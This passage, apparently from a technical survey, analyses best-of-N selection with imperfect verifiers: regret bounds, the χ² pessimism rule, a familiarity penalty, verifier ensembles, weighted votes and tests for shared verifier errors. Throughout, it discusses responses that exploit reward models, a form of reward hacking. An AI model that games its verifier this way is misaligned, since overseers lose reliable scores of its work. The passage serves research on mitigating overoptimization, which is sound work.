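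A matching theorem shows that regret can be as large as the second term. For any N, there is a case in which best-of-N has a regret of at least about ε√N. For example, one sample in N might be a bad response that the verifier overrates by ε√N. Such responses add only ε² to the mean squared error, but best-of-N draws at least one of them about 63% of the time. With ε = 0.05 and N = 100, the verifier overrates them by 0.5.

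Huang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical value. Their theorem concerns the worst case, which can differ for each N, so it does not prove that accuracy falls on any one question. Accuracy does fall on the shared question, but not on a question with no exploits.

When quality is graded, a few excellent responses may have to become far more probable, and a single cap on that increase works poorly. Even with the best choice of N, regret can be proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. At ε = 0.01, these values are 0.046 and 0.01.

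InferenceTimePessimism has a regret of at most about

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

once N is a sufficiently large multiple of 1/β, with an extra logarithmic factor. N does not appear in this bound, which is where the rule's minimum accuracy, described earlier, comes from. A large β wastes good responses, which is the second term, and a small β trusts the verifier too much, which is the third. The best balance is β = ε/√C, where all three terms equal ε√C and the rule matches the lower limit that applies to every rule.

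That β is a poor choice on the shared question. The verifier's error there is 0.31, which gives β = 0.17 and an accuracy of 82%, compared with 88% for a tuned cap. On the harder question, the formula gives β = 0.11 and an accuracy of 45%, compared with 73%. The formula protects against the worst errors of a given size, but the errors here are mostly harmless, such as scoring a common wrong answer 0.40 instead of 0. Tuning β on labelled questions finds the better values in the table.

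### Best-of-N against the χ² rule on real questions

The experiments used GSM8K, MATH, and the mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The generators were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-Mini, though not every generator ran on every task. The four verifiers had between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and N went up to 8,192. With the smallest verifier, OASST, on GSM8K, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while InferenceTimePessimism's rose and then levelled off.

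Huang and colleagues report the change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy relative to a single response, in percent. Each cell gives the result for InferenceTimePessimism with the best β, then the result for best-of-8,192.

| Task | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | Armo-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
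| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism did better in 8 of the 12 cases, but the margins of error, about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 on the others, overlap in all except the first. The choice of verifier mattered far more. Replacing OASST with Llama-RM raised the gain on MATH from about 3% to over 41% under either rule.

### Penalising what the verifier finds unfamiliar

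Yu and colleagues look for unusual responses inside the verifier itself. Their method, caution, reverses a technique from reinforcement learning called curiosity, which rewards a program for exploring situations that a small network predicts badly. Caution penalises responses that a small network predicts badly:

1. Take a layer of the verifier and record its internal features, the numbers that the layer produces for a given question and response.
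2. Have the generator answer many training questions. These need no labels.
3. Train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the verifier's features on these typical responses.
4. For a new response, compute the squared difference between the predicted and actual features. This is the penalty.
5. Subtract w times the penalty from the verifier's score and return the response with the highest result.

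The predictor was trained only on typical responses, so a large error suggests that the response is unlike them and that its score is unreliable. Disagreement among several verifiers also suggests uncertainty, but a selection rule can penalise uncertain samples using just one.

Yu and colleagues rescale the score and the penalty to each have mean 0 and variance 1 before combining them, so that w does not depend on the verifier's scale. In their experiments with different values of w, w = 1 means using the penalty alone, so w there must be a mixing weight that also shrinks the verifier's score, not the multiplier in the formula.

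In a case study, the verifier ranked a long, wrong solution to a laundry problem first among 1,000 responses, but the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct solution from 976th to first. Only the short solution gave its final answer in the requested format, so part of the benefit may come from recognising the right format, which a simple program could also check.

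Yu and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that a suitable penalty keeps the loss in quality compared with the best of the N responses below a fixed limit, while the loss under best-of-N grows roughly with √(ln N). The model assumes that responses are normally distributed lists of numbers, that true quality and verifier score are linear functions of them, and that the verifier errs only in directions that typical responses do not use.

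However, accuracy does not decline in this model. The quality of the best-of-N response also keeps rising with N, staying at a constant fraction of the best achievable, which is 71% if the verifier's errors vary as much as true quality does. The theorem therefore shows that caution makes better use of extra samples, but not that it prevents accuracy from falling.

### Where caution worked

The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the verifier was OASST, and N ranged from 1 to 512. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K training questions, so MATH-500 tests it on harder mathematics and Big-Bench-Hard on other subjects. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best N and at N = 512.

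| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, N = 512 | Big-Bench-Hard, peak | Big-Bench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Verifier with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution loses 1.5 points of accuracy after its peak, while best-of-N loses nearly 8. At N = 512, caution is still more accurate than the verifier is at any N, so it does better there than a tuned cap on N. On Big-Bench-Hard, caution reduces the loss from 15.6 points to 7.5, which is still steep.

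Yu and colleagues write that accuracy on GSM8K improves monotonically with N, but their main results show a small drop from 82.6% to 81.1%. The claim may hold for another version of their predictor, which had its highest accuracy, 82.2%, at N = 512 in a separate comparison of designs.

They also report relative gains of 4.2% over the verifier's peak accuracy and 15.5% over its final accuracy, or 3.3 and 11.1 percentage points. Both gains are calculated from caution's peak accuracy. When both rules use N = 512, the difference is 9.6 points.

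The bottom row shows that on MATH-500 and Big-Bench-Hard, choosing the most familiar response works better than combining familiarity with the score from the verifier, OASST. At N = 512 on Big-Bench-Hard, adding that score to the penalty halves accuracy, from 22.1% to 11.0%. At least a fifth of the questions had a correct response among the samples, but the response OASST scored highest was correct on only 1.7%, so a high score was a reason to distrust a response.

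On GSM8K, combining the verifier with the penalty helps a little. In a separate run with different weights, the penalty alone peaked at 81.3%, and the best mixture, which put 80% of the weight on the penalty, reached 82.1%. With 20% on the penalty, accuracy fell to 72.5% at N = 512, barely above the verifier's 71.2%, so the penalty needs a large weight to stop the decline.

The penalty alone cannot replace a verifier in general, because it favours the responses the generator usually writes, and on the shared question the most common response is wrong. Its good results suggest that this generator's usual responses were right more often than those OASST scored highly. The same may not be true with a verifier that performs well on the task.

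The choice of features to predict also matters. When the predictor learned to copy a random network instead of the verifier's own features, peak accuracy never exceeded the 78.9% of the verifier alone, and the best accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9%. A predictor's training error does not show how well it will select. A larger predictor copied the verifier's features more accurately but selected worse responses, with accuracy between 78.4% and 80.2% at N = 512, because it also predicted unusual responses well.

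### Is the χ² limit too conservative?

Yu and colleagues argue that InferenceTimePessimism struggles to beat a tuned cap because it is too conservative. The rule limits the distribution as a whole, so it holds back every rare response, whether or not the verifier is likely to be wrong about it. Adam Block, who helped design the rule, also co-wrote the paper that criticises it.

The discussion of caps included a question on which only one response in 1,000 is correct. Best-of-5,000 answers it correctly 99% of the time, because no wrong response outscores a correct one. If all the wrong responses score 0.40, InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.045, which worked well on both the shared question and the harder one, returns a correct response about 1% of the time, however many samples it draws. The rate stays low because the method can make any response at most (R − τ)/β times as likely as the generator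 does, or about 14 times here. A β of 0.0002 would solve this question, but on the shared question it would always return the exploit.

Huang and colleagues report that their rule sometimes beats best-of-N, for example by 3 to 7 points on MMLU and MATH with Gemma-RM and Armo-RM. But they ran best-of-N at N = 8,192 rather than at a tuned cap on N, so these results do not address the criticism. They expect little advantage over a tuned cap when answers are either right or wrong, because their bound for best-of-N is then close to optimal. They expect a larger advantage on graded tasks, such as judging whole proofs.

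Yu and colleagues base their criticism that the χ² rule is too conservative on the published results, and their main comparison does not include the rule. With a tuned β, it beats the best cap by 8 points on the shared questions and 15 on the harder ones, so it is not too conservative in principle. The evidence supports the narrower criticism that nobody has yet shown the rule to beat a tuned cap reliably on real right-or-wrong questions. A fair test would tune β, the cap and caution's weight on the same calibration set and compare all three on new questions.

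### What the penalties cost

All of these rules need N responses and N verifier scores, like best-of-N, and each adds something.

InferenceTimePessimism adds only a sort to best-of-N, though the published algorithm also draws a second set of responses. It can need more samples than best-of-N to reach its guarantee. Huang and colleagues prove that any rule that matches the lower limit on regret needs at least about 1/ε samples in the worst case, while best-of-N needs about ε^(−2/3) to reach its own weaker guarantee. For ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, that is 20 samples compared with about 7.

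Caution runs the predictor once per response and reuses the features that the verifier has already computed. Yu and colleagues say the penalty takes about as much compute as scoring, so adding it roughly doubles the total. The predictor is trained only once, but a new verifier has different features and needs a new predictor.

Regularized best-of-N runs the embedding model once per response and then compares every pair, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of N, from about 16,000 at N = 128 to 67 million at N = 8,192. Yu and colleagues call this impractical even for moderate N. Jinnai and colleagues list it as a limitation, but point to recent methods in which the number of comparisons grows only linearly with N.

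With the cosine similarity that Jinnai and colleagues use, N comparisons are enough to select the same response as all N² would. If every embedding has length 1, the similarity of two responses is the dot product of their embeddings, so a response's average similarity to all N responses is the dot product of its embedding with the average embedding. One can therefore average the embeddings once and compare each response with that average. All N² comparisons are still needed only for similarity measures that must process both texts together, such as a model that judges whether two summaries have the same meaning.

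## Combining several verifiers

Cautious selection rules use the features of the verifier that gave a score to judge how reliable the score is. A second verifier offers a more direct check, because a response that exploits one verifier may not exploit the other. Verifiers that jointly score each response form an ensemble, and best-of-N can rank responses by their combined score.

### Ways to combine the scores

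For K verifiers that score the same response, the common rules are:

- the mean of the K scores
- the minimum, which is the score of the harshest verifier
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the K scores from their mean
- a majority of yes/no verdicts, where each verifier accepts or rejects and the response with the most acceptances wins
- a weighted sum, with weights fitted on a calibration set

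The table applies the first four to invented scores from three verifiers, with λ = 2. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a yes.

| Response | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 2 × variance | Yes verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3 |
| Correct, but one verifier rejects it | 0.80, 0.80, 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 2 |
| Common wrong answer | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
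| Exploit of one verifier | 0.95, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Exploit of two verifiers | 0.95, 0.95, 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 3 |
| Exploit of all three | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3 |

A response that exploits one verifier ranks below both correct responses under every rule, and one that exploits all three never ranks below either. A response that exploits two verifiers ranks above the correct response under the mean, ties with it on verdicts, and ranks below it under the minimum. But if the only correct response in a batch is the one that a single verifier rejects, the minimum ranks it below the common wrong answer, while the other rules rank it above.

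The mean is safer in this table than it would be with the many reward models whose scores have no upper limit, because these scores can't exceed 1. If one verifier could give an exploit a score of 3, the mean would exceed 1 even if the other two scored it 0.20.

The minimum and the variance also require scores on a common scale. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses, which determines only the difference between two scores for the same question. One verifier can therefore score every response to a question 3 points lower than the other verifiers do, and the minimum would then depend on that verifier alone. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. With ready-made verifiers, one can subtract each verifier's average score over the N responses or convert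 its scores to percentiles. The scale also affects λ, because doubling every score quadruples the variance, so λ must be halved to keep the same ranking.

### Log-odds weights for yes/no verdicts

A majority counts every verdict equally, even if one verifier is far more accurate than the rest. Better weights follow from Bayes' rule. Suppose verifier i gives the right verdict with probability pᵢ, for correct and wrong responses alike, and the verifiers err independently. A yes from verifier i is then pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) times as likely for a correct response as for a wrong one, so it multiplies the odds that the response is correct by this ratio. A no divides the odds by the same ratio. Taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

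log-odds of being correct = ln(prior odds) + Σ ± wᵢ, with wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)),

where the sign is plus for a yes and minus for a no. The prior odds are the same for every response to a question, so ranking responses by the sum is enough.

Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the proof that these weights are optimal to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). With accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker verifiers cannot outvote the strong one, so the weighted vote matches its 90% accuracy, while a plain majority is right only 79% of the time. With accuracies of 80%, 70% and 70%, the two weaker verifiers can together outvote the strongest, and the weighted vote is right 83% of the time.

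Berend and Kontorovich also show that the weighted vote is wrong with probability at most e^(−Φ/2), where Φ = Σ(pᵢ − ½)wᵢ. Fifty independent verifiers that are each right 70% of the time have Φ = 8.5, which limits the error to 1.4%. A verifier that is right half the time has weight zero and adds nothing to Φ. One that is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight and adds as much as one that is right 70% of the time, because its reversed verdict is right 70% of the time.

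Verifiers often have quite different error rates on correct and wrong responses. If a verifier accepts a share t of correct responses and a share f of wrong ones, a yes changes the log-odds that a response is correct by ln(t/f), and a no changes them by ln((1 − t)/(1 − f)). The process reward model that Agrawal and colleagues examined accepted 95% of correct steps and 69% of wrong ones. If these rates held for whole responses, a yes would add only 0.32 and a no would subtract 1.82. Such a verifier is much more useful for ruling responses out than for confirming them.

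The accuracies have to be estimated, and a verifier that is right on every calibration response gets an infinite log-odds weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich instead analyse the weight p̂ᵢ − ½, where p̂ᵢ is the measured accuracy. This weight stays finite, but it can't take full advantage of one very accurate verifier. A guarantee for log-odds weights requires much more data. By Berend and Kontorovich's bound, estimating the weights of five verifiers with 70% accuracy to within 0.5, with 90% confidence, takes about 1,600 independent labelled responses. The bound is cautious, but responses to the same question are not independent, so a pool of them provides less information than the same number of independent responses.

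Berend and Kontorovich call independence the only truly restrictive assumption. Suppose an ensemble contains three copies of one verifier that is right 70% of the time and another verifier that is right 85% of the time. The copies have a total weight of 2.54 and the better verifier has a weight of 1.73, so the vote always follows the copies and is right 70% of the time. Dropping two of the copies would raise the vote's accuracy to 85%.

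### How shared errors limit the gain

The shared question shows how much accuracy depends on the verifiers being independent when N is large. We add a second verifier that gives the same scores as the first except on exploits. Each verifier gives 0.95 to the 1% of samples that exploit it and 0.20 to samples that exploit only the other. Best-of-N ranks responses by the lower of the two scores.

An exploit of only one verifier then has a combined score of 0.20 and loses to any correct response. If s is the share of all samples that exploit both verifiers, the accuracy is

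(1 − s)^N − (0.70 − s)^N.

With independent errors, one in 100 exploits of the first verifier also exploits the second, so s is one sample in 10,000.

| Exploits of the first verifier that also exploit the second | Peak | N = 10 | N = 32 | N = 100 | N = 256 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (same as one verifier) | 88% at N = 10 | 88% | 72% | 37% | 8% | 0% |
| Half | 93% at N = 12 | 92% | 85% | 61% | 28% | 1% |
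| One in ten | 98% at N = 16 | 96% | 97% | 90% | 77% | 37% |
| One in 100 (independent) | 99.7% at N = 23 | 97% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The second verifier has the same accuracy in every row. If its errors are independent of the first verifier's, best-of-N accuracy stays above 97% for hundreds of samples. If the two verifiers share half their exploits, adding the second raises peak accuracy by only 5 points, and accuracy starts to fall almost as early as it does with the first verifier alone.

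Adding independent verifiers delays the decline in accuracy but doesn't prevent it. A third one would reduce the samples that exploit all of them to one in a million and keep accuracy at 99.9% at N = 1,000. But if one sample in 1,000 exploits every verifier, accuracy at N = 256 cannot exceed 77%, however many verifiers the ensemble has. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, which suggests that real verifiers are far from independent.

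Taking the minimum score also leaves fewer correct responses near the top. Suppose each verifier independently gives a very low score to 20% of correct responses. With five verifiers, only 33% of correct responses get no very low scores. These make up about one in ten samples on the shared question, so drawing at least one with 95% probability takes 29 samples. A majority of three verifiers keeps 90% of correct responses, compared with 64% for the minimum of two, but lets through three exploits in 10,000 samples instead of one.

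Yes/no verifiers follow the same pattern. When best-of-N picks a response that all K verifiers accept, its accuracy at large N tends to the share of correct responses among those with K acceptances. For independent verifiers, this is

p·t^K / (p·t^K + (1 − p)·f^K).

With p = 0.30, t = 0.95 and f = 0.69, the limit is 37% for one verifier, 68% for five and 91% for ten. If all ten make the same mistakes, the limit stays at 37%.

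### The 2023 experiments with ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. Following Gao and colleagues, they replaced human judges with a large reward model. They used the 7-billion-parameter human-preference model from AlpacaFarm, which supplied both the training labels and the true reward. The generator had 1.4 billion parameters, and the main verifiers had 44 million. In some runs, they mislabelled 25% of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

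Each ensemble had five members, which all started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data with different random seeds. The seed set the initial values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

Coste and colleagues ran best-of-N with up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. True reward did not decline over this range when they ranked responses by the ensemble's lowest score, or by its mean score minus 0.5 times the variance. Ranking by the mean alone also avoided a decline when the labels were clean, but not with 25% label noise. At the largest N, the ensembles' true reward was up to about 30% higher than the average single verifier's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Ensembles of four and five verifiers performed similarly, and both did noticeably better than ensembles of three.

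Few best-of-N experiments go as far as 12,500 samples, so this is good evidence that conservative rules can hold true reward steady at large N. The percentage gains are less informative, because they compare the rules at an N where true reward under a single verifier may already have fallen, rather than at a tuned cap on N. The verifiers' errors were also favourable to combining, because they came from small model size, limited data and random label noise. None of these gives every verifier the same consistent bias, as human annotators might if they preferred long answers.

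Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained a T5 language model five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), using a different random seed each time. The seed determined the initial parameters and the sample of text the model saw. They then trained each pretrained model five times as a verifier, giving 25 verifiers per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model, like those of Coste and colleagues, with ensembles whose members did not.

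The 25 verifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of about one point or less, but they disagreed much more about the responses that best-of-N selected. The next table shows results for the largest verifiers on summaries of Reddit posts. One verifier picks the best of N summaries, and the others score that summary and pick their own.

| N | Score from the verifier that chose | Score from others with the same pretraining | Score from others with different pretraining | Same top choice, same pretraining | Same top choice, different pretraining |
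|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 74% | 62% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 57% | 40% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 43% | 26% |

As the number of samples N grows, the gap widens between the score a verifier gives its top-ranked summary and the scores other verifiers give that summary. Part of the high score therefore comes from quirks of the one verifier, and verifiers with the same pretraining share some of these quirks. Changing only the training seed gives less independent scores than changing the pretraining seed, but a new pretraining run takes far more compute.

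The gain in quality followed the same order. The next table shows how often an even larger T5 verifier scored the selected response above an unselected response from the same generator. N was 64 for summaries and 32 for AI assistant replies, and each ensemble had five members.

| Task and verifier size | One verifier | Different training seeds, mean | Different pretraining seeds, mean | Different pretraining seeds, minimum |
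|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Replies, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% | 77.6% |
| Replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

The mean usually performed best or close to it, unlike in the noisy runs of Coste and colleagues. Conservative rules did slightly better only with the smaller verifiers on summaries. The mean may have done well because N was small, which makes rare exploits matter less and the minimum's penalty on good responses matter more.

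In the table, one verifier with 770 million parameters beat five with 220 million each (1.1 billion in total) on summaries and roughly matched them on replies. For the same compute, a single larger verifier may be the better choice if one is available.

The larger T5 verifier was trained on the same preference data as the others and may share their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on this data, as a judge. Its ratings confirmed that ensembles were better than single verifiers on both tasks. Ensembles that varied the pretraining seed did significantly better than those that varied the training seed on summaries, but not on replies.

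These best-of-N tests stopped at 64 samples, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy decline. Reinforcement learning provides stronger evidence on shared errors because it pushed the generator much further from its usual responses. With an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds, the share of assistant replies written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. All members scored each change as an improvement, so neither taking the minimum score nor penalizing variance could have stopped it. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles capture uncertainty well in borderline cases, but far from the training data all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

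Later work has mostly tried to reduce the compute ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles with one shared network and several scoring layers, ensembles whose members differ in a small set of added weights (LoRA), and a method that averages the parameters of several verifiers into one. Members that share most of their network probably share many of their errors, though, and an averaged verifier gives only one score, so it can't show where the original verifiers disagree.

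### Fitting the weights on labelled questions

The rules so far treat all verifiers alike or weight them by their individual accuracies. SLOP (sharpened logarithmic opinion pool), from the 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues at Mitsubishi Electric, instead fits one weight per scorer on questions with known answers:

1. Draw responses to each calibration question and mark each one correct or wrong.
2. Score every response with each of the m scorers.
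3. Start with a weight of 1 for each scorer.
4. For each response, compute the weighted sum of its scores and subtract the generator's own score once, because the generator's probabilities have already shaped which responses appear.
5. Turn these totals into selection probabilities with an exponential, as in soft best-of-N.
6. Add up the probabilities of the correct responses, average over questions, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that increases this average. Repeat steps 4 to 6 a fixed number of times.

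Step 5 is needed to fit the weights even if the final system always returns the top response. The accuracy of ordinary best-of-N stays constant until a change in the weights makes a different response rank first, and then it jumps, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. The accuracy of soft selection changes smoothly with the weights.

The main experiment used 200 questions from the GSM8K test set for calibration and the other 1,119 for testing. Fitting took 500 steps. The scorers were four small language models (Gemma-3-1B, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-3.5-mini) rather than verifiers in the usual sense. Each model scored a response by the average log-probability it assigned per token, which measures how typical the text is for that model. Each model in turn also served as the generator.

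The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over values of N from 20 to 200. The best-of-N column shows the best of several versions, each of which used either a single scorer or the plain sum of all four.

| Generator | One response | Best-of-N | SLOP, random choice | SLOP, top score | All weights equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 56.0 |
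| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 71.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 84.3 |

SLOP, which returns the response with the highest weighted score, beat random selection with every generator. With the three weaker generators, it beat the best version of best-of-N by 1.4 to 3.4 points. With Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest, no method gained more than 3 points over a single response, and best-of-N was slightly ahead of SLOP. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy rose more steadily with N under SLOP than under the baselines. They tested N only up to 200, so exploits rarer than about one in 200 samples could still lower accuracy at larger N.

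Most of the gain came from the strongest model, Phi-3.5-mini, which the selection mostly followed. Wang and colleagues report that its fitted weight was about 34 when Gemma-3-1B was the generator and 35 when Qwen2-1.5B was, far more than any other scorer's. But a single response from Phi-3.5-mini is right 81.5% of the time, so on this task, answering once with it would beat using it to choose among as many as 200 responses from a weaker model. The experiment also had no majority-vote baseline, although GSM8K answers are easy to compare.

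Some weights were negative. In a separate experiment on multiple-choice questions about images, the team paired a real model with an artificial verifier whose accuracy they could set. When the verifier was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, its fitted weight turned negative, so its preference for an answer counted as evidence against that answer. If weights cannot be negative, the best option is to ignore such a verifier.

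A scorer that is better than chance can still get a negative weight in the best combination. Suppose scorer A gives the correct response an average lead of 1 over a wrong one, scorer B gives it an average lead of 0.3, and both leads are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. B alone is right 62% of the time. The best weights are proportional to 0.82 for A and −0.30 for B, because B's score mostly reflects the error it shares with A, and subtracting it cancels part of that error. This combination is right 86% of the time, compared with 84% for A alone and 77% for the plain sum.

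Negative weights may be risky at large N. They raise the combined score of responses that a scorer rates very low, so a large batch may contain strange text that is selected for its extremely low log-probability, which has no lower limit. When Qwen2-1.5B was the generator, the fitted weight of Gemma-3-1B was −9.4. Capping how much any single scorer can add would limit this risk.

Wang and colleagues also derive how correlation limits an ensemble, for questions with two possible answers and scorers with normally distributed leads. If each of m scorers has an average lead of 1 with standard deviation σ, and every pair has correlation η, the best combination is right with probability

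Φ(√(m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1))))),

where Φ here is the normal distribution function. With σ = 1, one scorer is right 84% of the time. Four independent scorers reach 98%. With a correlation of 0.5, four reach 90%, and an unlimited number reach only 92%.

The same theory gives a shortcut for finding weights. From pairs of correct and wrong responses, one measures each scorer's average lead and the covariances between the leads, then multiplies the inverse of the covariance matrix by the vector of average leads. With Qwen3-0.6B as the generator, these weights reached 76.2%, about the same as the fitted weights. With Gemma-3-1B they reached 43.4%, no better than a single response, probably because the scores were so strongly correlated that inverting the matrix magnified small measurement errors. Fitting the weights directly is safer but can also fail. Refitted weights gave mixed results in the robot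 study by Khattar and colleagues.

### Many weak verifiers and few labels

Fitted weights need labels, which are often scarce. Weak supervision estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree. With three independent yes/no verifiers, if two have accuracies a and b and agree at rate g, then 2g − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1). The three pairs give three equations for the three unknown accuracies, which can be solved without any labels. For example, agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% imply accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

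This calculation gives the wrong accuracies when verifiers share errors. If the second and third verifiers made some of the same mistakes and agreed 74% of the time instead of 62%, the equations would give accuracies of 78%, 92% and 78%. This would greatly underestimate the first verifier, which is the best, and overestimate the other two. Without labels, the calculation can't distinguish verifiers that agree because they are correct from verifiers that agree because the same exploit fooled them.

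Weaver, the system in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), combines the verdicts of several language-model judges with weights learned in this general way. Its evaluation does vary the number of samples K, and compares Weaver with majority voting and an unweighted ensemble. However, it summarises the results with fitted curves of the form

floor + (ceil − floor) × exp(−ζK^(−α)) × (1 − (1 − π)^(K^γ)).

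For positive parameters and π between 0 and 1, the last two factors can only rise with K. The curve can therefore level off but never fall, and its upper limit is an extrapolation. The fit for majority voting on MMLU-Pro with an 8-billion-parameter generator has an upper limit of 100%, which is implausible for a vote among samples from a generator with habitual mistakes. Only the measured accuracies can show whether Weaver prevents a decline, and only up to the largest K tested.

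Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, applied Weaver to room plans and posters. For each task description, GPT-5.4 wrote short programs that check, for instance, whether chairs face a table or overlap. A user labelled about ten example layouts. The team combined the programs' verdicts in four ways: majority vote, logistic regression on the labelled examples, using only the program most accurate on those examples, and Weaver, which also uses unlabelled layouts.

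All four combinations detected good layouts better than language models that judged the layouts directly, raising the F1 score, which balances missed good layouts against wrongly accepted bad ones, by up to seven times. Weaver generally did best, but only after Zhang and colleagues filtered out programs that did badly on the labelled examples. Ten labels are few for such a filter, since an 80% accuracy measured on ten examples has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

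The paper's generator revises a layout after each rejection until the combined verifier accepts one. This is similar to stopping at the first sample that scores above a threshold. None of the paper's three main claims is about how accuracy changes as the number of samples, N, grows.

*Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) increases the number of verifiers along with the number of candidate responses. Each verifier is a language model that checks a different aspect of a response, and the method, BoN-MAV, combines their verdicts with best-of-N. Adding verifiers improved results across several domains and generators, and several weak verifiers together could improve a stronger generator. Results improved even when every verifier was based on the generator's own model.

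That last setup is convenient, but shared errors are most likely there because all verdicts come from one set of parameters. Different instructions may make the verifiers look for different mistakes, but they may still all miss the mistakes that the model can't recognise. The paper's central finding is about adding verifiers and doesn't establish that accuracy stays level when N becomes large.

### Measuring shared errors before paying for a second verifier

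A second verifier is worth its compute if it rejects the responses that exploit the first. One can check this on a small sample without scoring the whole pool again:

1. Take the calibration questions, with stored responses that the first verifier has scored and a program has marked correct or wrong.
2. Run best-of-N with the first verifier at the N planned for use, and collect the wrong responses that it returns although a correct one was available.
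3. For the same questions, collect some correct responses and some randomly chosen wrong ones.
4. Score only these responses with the second verifier.
5. Compute the share of the exploits from step 2 that the second verifier also scores above the correct responses. This is the shared-error rate.
6. Compute the same share for the random wrong responses. If the two are about equal, the errors are close to independent. If the first is much higher, the verifiers share weaknesses.
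7. Multiply the first verifier's exploit rate by the shared-error rate to estimate how many exploits would survive.

A shared-error rate of one half leaves exploits at 0.5% of samples, and the earlier table gives the resulting accuracy. Step 3 also shows how many correct responses the second verifier would reject, which is the drawback of taking the minimum of the verifiers' scores.

If none of 30 exploits fools the second verifier, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, because the 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials. At that rate, accuracy on the shared question would be only 77% at N = 256. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 exploits, none of which fools the verifier. They should come from many questions, because ten exploits that end in the same wrong answer provide little more information than one. Scoring 300 exploits, 300 correct responses and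 300 random wrong ones takes less than 1% of the work of scoring 256 responses to each of 500 questions.

Overall agreement between two verifiers is a poor substitute for this test. In the example, the verifiers give the same score to 98% of samples when their errors are independent and to 99% when they share half their exploits, but accuracy at N = 256 is 97% in the first case and 28% in the second. Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison of each verifier's top choices as N grows is more informative, but without labels it can reveal only errors on which the verifiers disagree.

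If the second verifier passes the test, it doesn't have to score all N responses. Under the minimum rule, one can sort the responses from highest to lowest by the first verifier's score, then run the second verifier down the list and record the lower of the two scores for each response. One can stop when the next response's first score is no higher than the highest recorded score so far, because no remaining response can beat it. On the shared question with independent errors and N = 100, this takes about two runs of the second verifier instead of 100 and still returns a response with the highest minimum score.
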